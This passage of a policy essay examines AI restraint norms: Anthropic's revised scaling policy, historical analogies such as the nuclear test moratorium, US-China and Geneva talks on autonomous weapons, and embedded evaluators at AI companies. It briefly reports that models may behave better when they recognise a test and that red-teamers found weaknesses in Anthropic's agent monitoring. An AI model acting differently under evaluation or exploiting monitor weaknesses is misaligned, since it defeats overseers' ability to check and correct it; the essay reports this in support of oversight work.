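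Outsiders found it hard to tell whether the company had reached that point. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators with access to confidential data agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains that she thought it had. Readers could not settle the question because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D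 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

On November 10, Anthropic told investors in a share filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on the company's news or policy pages.

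This only partly resembles Challenger. Anthropic moved the threshold more than once, and did so as its models approached it. But it logged every change, published marked-up copies of most new versions of the policy, and eventually declared the threshold met when it could probably have justified waiting. NASA's engineers, by contrast, kept finding reasons to say that the joint was still safe. Drift may be a greater danger after the declaration, because at this threshold the policy no longer requires a pause and mostly requires research, monitoring and reporting.

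### One whisky commercial

A norm can weaken over years, but it can also collapse within months. American distillers agreed in 1936 not to advertise spirits on the radio and extended the ban to television in 1948, though no law required it. They wanted to avoid offending a public that had recently repealed Prohibition, and they kept to the ban for almost half a century while brewers and winemakers advertised freely.

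In June 1996 Seagram, one of the largest distillers, ran a commercial for its Crown Royal whisky on a television station in Corpus Christi, Texas. President Clinton publicly asked the company to reconsider. The distillers' trade association had no real way to punish such an important member, and in November it repealed its ban on such commercials for all members.

The breach was only part of the reason. Spirits had been losing ground to beer and wine since around 1980, and many distillers thought the ban unfairly implied that whisky was more harmful than beer. Each of them may have wanted to advertise but hesitated to be the first to face public anger. Once Seagram had advertised, a competitor that stayed off television would lose customers to Seagram as well as to the brewers. When members privately stop supporting a norm, it still looks strong until somebody breaks it, because nobody has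 had to say that they no longer support it.

After the association's repeal, local stations and cable channels accepted liquor commercials, but the main national networks still refused them. NBC agreed to accept them in December 2001, but members of Congress and medical groups objected so strongly that it reversed the decision within three months. The networks had their own reputations to protect, so they maintained the restraint for years after the distillers had given it up.

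Anthropic's position in early 2026 was a little like Seagram's, since many companies had modelled their safety frameworks on its policy. Williams and Freund feared that others would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken theirs. AI companies have not rushed to do so as the distillers did, and OpenAI has added requirements. One explanation is that the AI companies soon had alarming security incidents, whereas nothing happened in 1996 to remind distillers why they had stayed off the air.

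### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, led the rewrite. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a personal defence of the rewrite, argues that the policies were always meant mainly to make companies work harder on safeguards, provide tested ideas for future laws, and build agreement about the risks, rather than to bring about a voluntary pause. METR's original proposal already suggested that a careful developer might continue if reckless ones would not stop.

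Karnofsky also thinks experience exposed a flaw in the old policy, which assumed that evidence of danger would become clear at about the time a model crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer show that the risk of its models helping novices make biological weapons was low, so it activated ASL-3. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped when the evidence was this unclear might only convince others that it was raising a false alarm.

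The next safety levels would have been much harder to reach. Anthropic's leaders thought that within two years its models might well need protection from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it that fast without pausing, perhaps for years, or taking some other step that would set the company back about as much. Anthropic (2026) cites a study in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest level of security currently impossible. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would halt the company, its staff had a strong incentive to find that it had not. By this argument, the promise to pause was making Anthropic less honest in its risk assessments.

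Mowshowitz accepts much of this but still thinks Anthropic broke an important promise. People had relied on it when deciding where to work and how far to trust the company. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees told him the policy would bind the company even if it was later tempted to break it. In 2023 Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger rebuked a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Hubinger now says he was describing the conditions as they stood and did not claim they would never change. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic benefited from the impression that the policy was binding, because it helped the company recruit people who cared about safety and answer its critics.

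The escape clause only partly answers this charge. The version in force until 2026 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if someone else passed a threshold first without equivalent safeguards. The new policy lets Anthropic do so even if it is the first to pass the threshold. Drake Thomas, an employee who supports the rewrite, disclosed that staff could read early discussion of a similar change from January 2025, more than a year before the public heard of it. Thomas thought the company and many employees, himself included, had presented the early commitments as much more ironclad than they were, and that this deserved criticism.

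Mowshowitz argues that a company like Anthropic may be right to break a bad promise but should still face a penalty for it. When no court enforces a promise, most of that penalty is people's anger, and it would largely disappear if they judged each revision purely on its merits, as Karnofsky wishes they would. A commenter on Karnofsky's post says that he and Amodei have large financial interests in Anthropic's success, Karnofsky through marriage. This does not refute the defence, but it is a good reason to want promises that cannot easily be rewritten by the people who profit from breaking them.

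Williams and Freund compare three choices Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind its rivals. It could have kept the wording and used the escape clause, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something in return, as it did with its risk reports and public goals. They prefer the third, although their first reaction to the update was negative and they note that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

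Anthropic's policy had always allowed revisions, so the change did not break the letter of it, and the company announced the change before it had to choose between pausing and defying its own rules. But the meaning of a promise also depends on what the speaker knowingly lets others believe. An engineer who joined in 2024 because colleagues said the company would stop if necessary could reasonably feel that it had broken its word. Anthropic's worst failing, harder to defend than the rewrite itself, was probably its silence during 2025, when it was already discussing the change and people outside were still relying on the old promise.

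It was also of doubtful legitimacy in Ingham's sense, because the rules permitted it but many observers disagreed that they did. TIME reported that Anthropic was dropping the central pledge of its policy, while Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, denied that it was making "any kind of U-turn". Each side then had grounds to suspect the other, much as Ingham's theory predicts. Critics asked why they should believe Anthropic's new commitments, and Mowshowitz wants the company to stop using the word "commitment". One of his readers complained that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking its safety promises than OpenAI for never taking safety seriously. If other developers draw the same conclusion, they will promise less.

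However, the camps overlap more than they do in Ingham's theory. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable, that abandoning it was right, and that Anthropic should answer for having made the promise. Anthropic could have reduced the suspicion by publishing its draft early. The new version took effect the day the company announced it, so outsiders could only react after it had decided.

### When giving up a norm is right

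In Ingham's theory, committed democrats face a dilemma when their opponents have stopped holding back. If they respond with lawful but disputed measures, they may make it harder for citizens to recognise and resist a real attack on democracy. If they keep forbearing, their opponents may gain enough power to carry one out. Forbearance is worthwhile only if it preserves trust, and it preserves less if the opponents are going to destroy that trust anyway.

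Anthropic faced a similar dilemma. Democrats who answer hardball with hardball may stop their opponents from winning an election, and the harm is mostly to trust, but an AI developer that responds to a rival's carelessness by moving faster may itself cause the disaster it fears. A rival's misconduct is therefore a weaker excuse for a developer than for a party, unless staying in the race lets the developer make the others safer. Karnofsky and Amodei believe that it does, but outsiders have little evidence to check this.

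The political theorist Corey Robin rejects the assumption that losing norms is usually bad. He argued in a 2018 essay, *Democracy Is Norm Erosion*, that democracy advances by breaking norms that protect hierarchy and domination. American history offers plenty of support. Restoring the rights of Black Americans in the South, for example, required upsetting the toleration between the parties after the Civil War.

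Some AI norms have also been worth breaking. OpenAI broke with the custom of full publication over GPT-2, and if it hadn't, the idea that a developer might withhold a dangerous model would have taken hold more slowly. A custom among companies of never criticising one another's safety work would also deserve to end, even if it helped them get along.

Robin's argument doesn't establish which norms deserve to go, and almost anyone who breaks one can claim a good cause. Seagram could reasonably argue that it was being treated unfairly, since a measure of whisky contains roughly as much alcohol as a can of beer. It helps to ask who gains from the change and who bears the risk. Opponents of segregation broke with a comfortable arrangement to protect the people it harmed, and often suffered greatly for doing so. When a developer drops a promise to pause, it keeps its customers and investors, while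 much of the added risk falls on people who had no say in the decision. The developer may still be right, but it needs better evidence than its own judgment that the world is safer with it in the lead.

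## Restraint between governments

Governments have promised one another much less about AI than companies have promised the public. No treaty specifically governs how states may use AI in war. The United States and China have exchanged brief statements at summ meetings and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. A larger group of states at the United Nations has agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons but has not decided whether they will be binding.

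### The United States and China

The firmest understanding so far, and also the narrowest, came on November 16, 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States had already adopted this policy in 2022, together with Britain and France, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

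The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches was easy to make, because few leaders would want to give up that decision. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Its designers considered making the system fully automatic, but the Soviet Union left the final step to a few officers in a bunker.

The Lima sentence also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still sort the radar and satellite data a president would use to judge whether missiles are coming, and a president with ten minutes to respond would have little chance to question the result. In February 2023 the United States proposed broader wording in a draft declaration on military AI, which called for human control over everything critical to "informing" a nuclear decision. It dropped that passage from the final version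 in November 2023.

Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, but American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the two leaders met. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical texts from the two governments. Both governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference is that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI".

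Neither text commits either country to any restraint. The channel could still support restraint by preventing misunderstandings. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by mistake, for example, Washington could explain what had happened before Beijing treated it as an attack. But China would have to believe the explanation, and a government that had ordered the attack would also call it a mistake.

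Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, and accounts of this meeting are harder to reconcile. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account said that both countries should keep AI "always under human control", without singling out the armed forces. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the most specific account. He told CNBC on November 20 that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

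Even Bessent's version allows two readings. In *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, Faisal (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and also that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". If a drone picks out and destroys a single truck, the first phrase would require a human to be involved, but the second might not, because hardly anyone would call that a major military action. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

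The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima one, but it is much weaker. After the Lima meeting in 2024, each government had published a sentence that the other could cite. If an American officer now complained that a Chinese drone had fired without human approval, China could reply that it had never published any promise about drones.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so a single government can block any proposal.

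Most governments want rules on autonomous weapons. On October 29, 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold cites as evidence of broad support for international controls (*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing laws of war already cover these weapons and raised procedural objections.

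In early September, before the November conference, American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours cutting provisions from an expert group's draft of the text, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation. They removed requirements that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, and a clause under which humans would verify targets identified by AI before a strike. Ten weeks later Bessent said in a television interview that humans should always be involved. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a government may intend to keep humans involved and still refuse to be bound to it. But other governments have good reason to give more weight to the text that American lawyers fought over than to Bessent's remark.

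The conference in November began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of the advocacy group Lex International, describes how the wording changed through the last night. By Friday afternoon the protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, and then it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still said that states would "negotiate" and that the instrument would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three they were no longer in the text.

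The states finally agreed on November 21 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of government experts will draft it in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was more guarded, calling it a glass "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russia and the United States can each still veto a binding text.

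China has sounded more willing, and since 2018 it has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In a 2022 paper it described the unacceptable kind as a weapon that, among other things, can't be switched off once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns to do more than its users expected. No sensible military would want such a weapon, so China could accept the ban and still develop almost everything its army might want.

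### The Pentagon's own limits

The most detailed American limit on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Defense Department wrote for itself. The current version, from January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each shot, but senior officials must review most new ones before the department develops and fields them. Other countries can read the directive but have no say in what counts as appropriate. In this respect it resembles a company's safety framework, and the department can rewrite it just as easily.

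In June 2026 Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, and by late September the government had not published a new version, according to a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua by Tan (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The new version may be better evidence of American intentions than the Geneva text, because American officers will have to follow it.

On September 30 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes together under a four-star officer. *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’* (Weeks, 2026) quotes him promising the "fastest peacetime shift in modern military history". An internal memo of November 30 sets deadlines of January 7 for choosing the command's first commander and October 1, 2027 for beginning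 operations. Congress must authorise a new combatant command. But *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under the memo, the defense secretary is expected to delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

The command does not breach any promise, since human pilots may steer many of its drones remotely. But it will make restraint harder. In Ukraine, jamming cuts the radio link between drone and pilot so often that both armies have fitted some drones with software that steers the last stretch to a target the pilot has chosen. A command that wants to fly thousands of cheap drones at once will face the same jamming and have too few pilots, so it will have strong reasons to let the software choose the target as well.

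### Whether a norm exists

The limit on nuclear decisions comes close to being a restraint norm. A leader who announced that a computer would decide when to launch would face outrage at home and abroad, so the limit passes Whittington's test of blame. But even a leader who didn't care what others thought would probably keep control of the weapons, and no government has yet had to give up anything to comply.

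There is much less evidence of a norm on other weapons. Armed drones that choose their own targets have reportedly been used in a few conflicts, but no army is known to use them on a large scale. This may only be because they are not yet good enough. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Turkish-made drones in Libya could attack without a link to an operator and may have done so in 2020. The report received worldwide press coverage, but no government imposed sanctions over the drones' autonomy. If a norm had existed, there would probably have been some reaction beyond the press coverage.

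Most states expect restraint on autonomous weapons, but the states best able to build them have mostly declined to join. At a February 2026 conference on military AI in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration of principles, but the United States and China did not. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon has also refused to accept a supplier's limit on fully autonomous weapons. For now, the major powers are discussing a norm but deliberately keeping the discussion vague.

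### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain once stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without signing anything. After an American hydrogen bomb covered a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive dust in 1954, campaigns against testing spread across the world. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of tests, announced that it would stop if the others did. The United States and Britain went ahead with their own series, which were about to begin. In August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, when the three powers were to begin negotiating a ban in Geneva. Britain made a similar offer.

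The Soviet Union had resumed testing in the meantime and exploded two more bombs in the first days of November. Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its offer but that it would not test for the time being. The Soviet tests then stopped, and the moratorium began with each side watching whether the other would test.

The negotiators could not agree on inspections. On December 29, 1959, Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing once its commitment expired at the end of the year, but would give notice first. The Soviet Union repeated that it would not test unless the Western powers did. The United States thus formally left the moratorium 20 months before it collapsed, but kept to it in practice.

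France had never joined. It exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. Soviet diplomats complained that France was testing for the benefit of its NATO allies, and warned that this might force the Soviet Union to resume testing.

On July 10, 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that nuclear tests would resume in the autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov passed him a note arguing that this would mainly help the Americans, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the other guests at dinner. The Soviet Union announced the decision publicly on August 30 and set off the first explosion on September 1. More than 50 others followed in about two months, including the largest in history.

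The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks, but took until April 1962 to start a major series in the atmosphere. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes.

The Soviet government could argue that it had kept its word, since France had tested and the United States had declared itself free to. Most people in the West thought this a pretext, because the United States had not resumed testing. Eisenhower's statement probably did not cause the Soviet decision, but it made the decision easier to defend. Leaders of 25 non-aligned states were meeting in Belgrade on the day the Soviet Union resumed testing, and President Kennedy was annoyed at how mildly they responded. They might have had stronger grounds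 to condemn the Soviet Union if both sides had clearly promised not to test.

The Soviet breach of the nuclear test moratorium in 1961 also shows the risk of relying on detection. Everyone knew about the breach at once, and the United States resumed its own tests within a fortnight. The prospect of a quick response did not deter Khrushchev, because his scientists had prepared in secret while the American laboratories were less ready, which gave him a lead of several months in large tests. Two countries that agreed to pause AI training would face the same problem, because either could design its next training run during the pause and start it on the day it withdrew.

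### The nuclear taboo

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 and far more bombs than the Soviet Union for years afterwards. It fought a costly stalemate in Korea, lost a war in Vietnam, and attacked Iraq in 1991, all against opponents without nuclear weapons of their own.

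Tannenwald's explanation is that leaders and the public came to see nuclear weapons as a separate kind of weapon that a civilised country does not use. The belief did not exist in 1945, when most Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima. Anti-nuclear movements and governments without nuclear weapons spread it over the following decades, often against American wishes, as did the Soviet Union for its own reasons. Tannenwald also thinks the taboo had the side effect of making very destructive conventional bombing seem more acceptable, because it singled out nuclear weapons as unacceptable.

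Some of the best evidence for the nuclear taboo comes from people who wanted to get rid of it. According to the record of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. They evidently felt a constraint that did not come from their own consciences. In 1991, by contrast, American officials hardly considered a nuclear attack on Iraq. Colin Powell, the country's top general, commissioned a study of the option at the defense secretary's request, but he disliked the results and had the study destroyed.

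Those who credit deterrence point out that a nuclear attack on Korea or Vietnam might have brought in the Soviet Union or China, and in the early 1950s Soviet bombers could already reach American allies. The bombs may also have been of little use. Korea offered few suitable targets, American planners wanted to save a limited stockpile for a war in Europe, and a study for the Pentagon in the 1960s cast doubt on whether small nuclear weapons would help in Vietnam. By this account, leaders held back because a nuclear attack would not have benefited them, and gave moral reasons afterwards.

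T. V. Paul, another political scientist, takes a middle position and calls non-use a tradition. Leaders worry about their country's reputation and about setting a precedent that others might use against them, but they don't regard nuclear use as unthinkable. Surveys suggest that many citizens don't regard it as unthinkable either. In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published an experiment in which Americans read about a hypothetical war with Iran. Nearly 60 percent approved of a nuclear attack that would kill two million civilians in an Iranian city if it saved about 20,000 American soldiers.

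Deterrence seems sufficient to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other. It explains much less well why Britain did not threaten Argentina with nuclear weapons in 1982, or why Argentina was not afraid to invade islands that belonged to a nuclear power. The survey weakens the idea of deep public revulsion at using nuclear weapons, but presidents and generals make these decisions, and they must consider how allies would react. Paul's version requires only that concern, which is enough for a restraint norm.

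The history of the nuclear taboo gives supporters of AI rules some hope. Like those rules, the taboo began as talk, and the strongest military power opposed it for years. But it had two advantages that AI rules lack. People had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and they could tell whether a country had used the bomb.

### What is different about AI

The use of autonomous weapons is harder to detect than a nuclear explosion. Seismometers in other countries record a nuclear explosion, and one above ground also scatters radioactive dust. A drone that chose its own target can leave the same wreckage as one that a pilot steered, and a software update may be enough to turn one into the other. A government accused of letting machines kill could say that a soldier had approved the strike. Development is just as hard to check. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its computers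 are training AI for weapons or for customer service.

It is also unclear what states would be refraining from. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that two armies can easily settle on "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much and where. Nuclear restraint had unclear cases too. During the moratorium, American scientists secretly carried out a few dozen experiments in which nuclear material released less energy than a pound of TNT, though these were clearly different from destroying a city.

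With autonomous weapons, the difficult cases fall between full human control and full autonomy. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Ships have carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles since about 1980, and a landmine explodes without anyone deciding to detonate it. A rule against all autonomy would ban the ships' guns, which few people object to, and a narrower rule has to define how much autonomy it prohibits.

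"Human involvement" is no clearer. According to the Washington Post investigation that NV summarises, American forces used an Anthropic chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If one officer had checked 1,000 targets in a day without a break, each would have received less than a minute and a half. Twenty officers working around the clock could have given each target almost half an hour. In either case, a government could truthfully say that humans had made the decisions, but only the twenty officers would have had much chance of finding a mistake.

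The last difference is who holds the capability. In 1958 three governments owned every nuclear weapon, and when they decided to stop testing, their laboratories stopped. Trump and Xi can give orders to their armies, but private companies develop the most capable AI models and sell them to both civilians and soldiers. A company can add its own restraint by refusing to supply a weapon, as Anthropic did, but a government can then turn to a competitor.

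Companies also make AI available to people who took no part in any agreement. In 1961, a single outsider, France, gave the Soviet Union an excuse to resume nuclear testing. The Washington Post found that people in Yemen and Iran had already used chatbots in attempts to develop weapons or attack American troops. A company can close such accounts once it notices them, but that doesn't stop people who use open-weight models.

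## What keeps a restraint in place

People who work inside an AI company can often find out what satellites cannot show, such as what models it is training. If they are allowed to tell others, rivals and governments no longer have to take the company's promises on trust. Restraint can also last because staff and customers would object if it ended, because rivals have agreed to it, or because the law requires it.

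### Evaluators inside the company

Resident inspectors have successfully monitored agreements between hostile states. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Until 2001 each could keep up to 30 inspectors at a missile plant on the other's territory. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile that partly resembled a banned one, so American inspectors measured what left the gate and could X-ray some containers. They only had to determine whether banned missiles were leaving the plant, and they reported to the government that most wanted to catch a violation.

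In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to something similar without waiting for other companies. Under his plan, embedded evaluators check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. A METR team began receiving "employee-like access" in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR employees now have company equipment and desks at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

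Outsiders used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company developing it long before release, and it may behave better when it recognises a test.

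Insiders do find weaknesses. In March 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees attacked the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR's *Updates* records a similar exercise at OpenAI, which METR carried out with the nonprofit Redwood Research and published in October. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

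Evaluators are not fully free to tell others what they find. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. None of them could veto the report, but each could redact its own non-public information or drop out without METR disclosing it. METR admits that needing good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which would be especially useful to a developer deciding whether to hold back.

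*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic's embedded evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto, though Anthropic can require some redactions. Anthropic used a similar right heavily in METR's November assessment of its research speed. METR could disclose that the redactions covered most of the evidence it had found most informative, and could list in general terms what it had to leave out, such as estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a sensible reason, since a detailed account of faster research would help rivals speed up too, but rivals also need to know about Anthropic's research speed to judge whether it is slowing down. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power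 between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

An evaluator could answer narrow questions, as the inspectors at Votkinsk did, and so reassure rivals without revealing a company's methods. Suppose METR had staff at three companies and reported each month whether all three had waited 14 days before using a new model for research. The staff could probably tell from usage logs, and they would discover a breach within weeks, soon enough to make restraint worthwhile in many of the repeated games described earlier.

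Verifying that a model is safe is much harder. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies seldom make safety claims precise enough to be proven false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Even an evaluator with full access to a company may therefore have to rely on judgment, and if the company redacts the evidence, the public has to rely on that judgment too.

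### Staff, customers and the public

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI research might soon become automated and that competition kept each company from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask any company to slow down, nor did they threaten to leave if nothing happened.

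Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the statement, so it was hardly a revolt against company leaders. When it had 1,134 signatories, nearly half worked at Anthropic and almost a quarter had signed anonymously. Fortune (2026) found its language careful and slightly vague. At the time, the government was restricting access to new models and had published few rules for doing so.

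The statement may have mattered most to the employees themselves. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. An engineer who had privately wanted a slower race now knew that over a thousand people in the industry shared the worry, and that they knew this about each other. In an assurance game, this shared knowledge gives each company more reason to expect restraint from the others, although the engineer could not tell how many signatories would accept a loss to their own company.

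Sam Altman soon told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Amodei used the statement's phrase for his own plan, and other chief executives endorsed the idea. But the Hugging Face break-in also happened in July, and Altman called it the first breach he had felt "viscerally", so it is impossible to know how much the signatures contributed. The September accord brought promises of audits but no means of slowing the whole industry. IFP, a Washington think tank, examined the employees' argument after more than 1,300 people had signed, and concluded that some preparation was warranted, though the likely acceleration and its dangers were still poorly understood.

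Staff have far more power when they threaten to leave. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees said they might move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him. He returned within a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The dismissal had also put a planned share sale at risk, and many employees stood to gain from that sale, which valued the company at about $86 billion. Employees could use the same threat to enforce a safety promise, but they would often be risking the value of their own shares.

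A single resignation can still help change a company's policy. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported on these agreements that May, OpenAI abandoned them and said it would not cancel former employees' shares. This made it easier for others to speak out about safety. But people who resign also lose access to information and their influence over decisions, and they may start another competing company, as Anthropic's founders did.

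Customers can reward restraint if they can recognise it. In April 1990, after a boycott and secretly filmed footage of dolphins dying in tuna nets, the American canner StarKist announced that it would stop buying tuna caught by encircling dolphins. Its two main rivals followed the same day. Shoppers could look for a "dolphin safe" label, which Congress defined in law later that year. Someone who pays for a chatbot can't tell from its answers whether the developer postponed a training run. They would need an evaluator's report or a similar label.

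### The race to the top

Amodei believes AI companies can also push one another towards better behaviour, mainly by competing for staff. He calls this the "race to the top". When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

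Safety frameworks spread in roughly this way. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Tests of internal monitoring also took place at Anthropic first and then at OpenAI. Recruits were only part of the cause. Governments asked for frameworks at the Seoul summit, and METR had said it wanted to repeat its monitoring exercise at other companies.

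Competition for staff is most likely to spread practices that a recruit can easily describe and a rival can easily adopt. Few engineers would reject an offer because a company had postponed training by four weeks when Anthropic had postponed it by six. Many also want to work on the best models and own shares that rise in value, so this competition rewards speed as well as caution.

Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In November METR estimated that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on the company's main index of capabilities, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the finding less than two months after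 Amodei called for a slower pace. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, so the figure does not measure how much the race to the top contributed, but it does suggest that a company can advocate slowing down while its own research speeds up.

In Li Gan's model of the AI race, a third competitor raises the risk of catastrophe from 53 to 75 percent. If Anthropic is the third company, its influence would have to cut that risk by nearly 30 percent to offset its presence. The required cut may be much smaller, because Anthropic's engineers and investors would probably have gone to other AI companies if it had never existed. Amodei thinks the company's record supports the strategy, but nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

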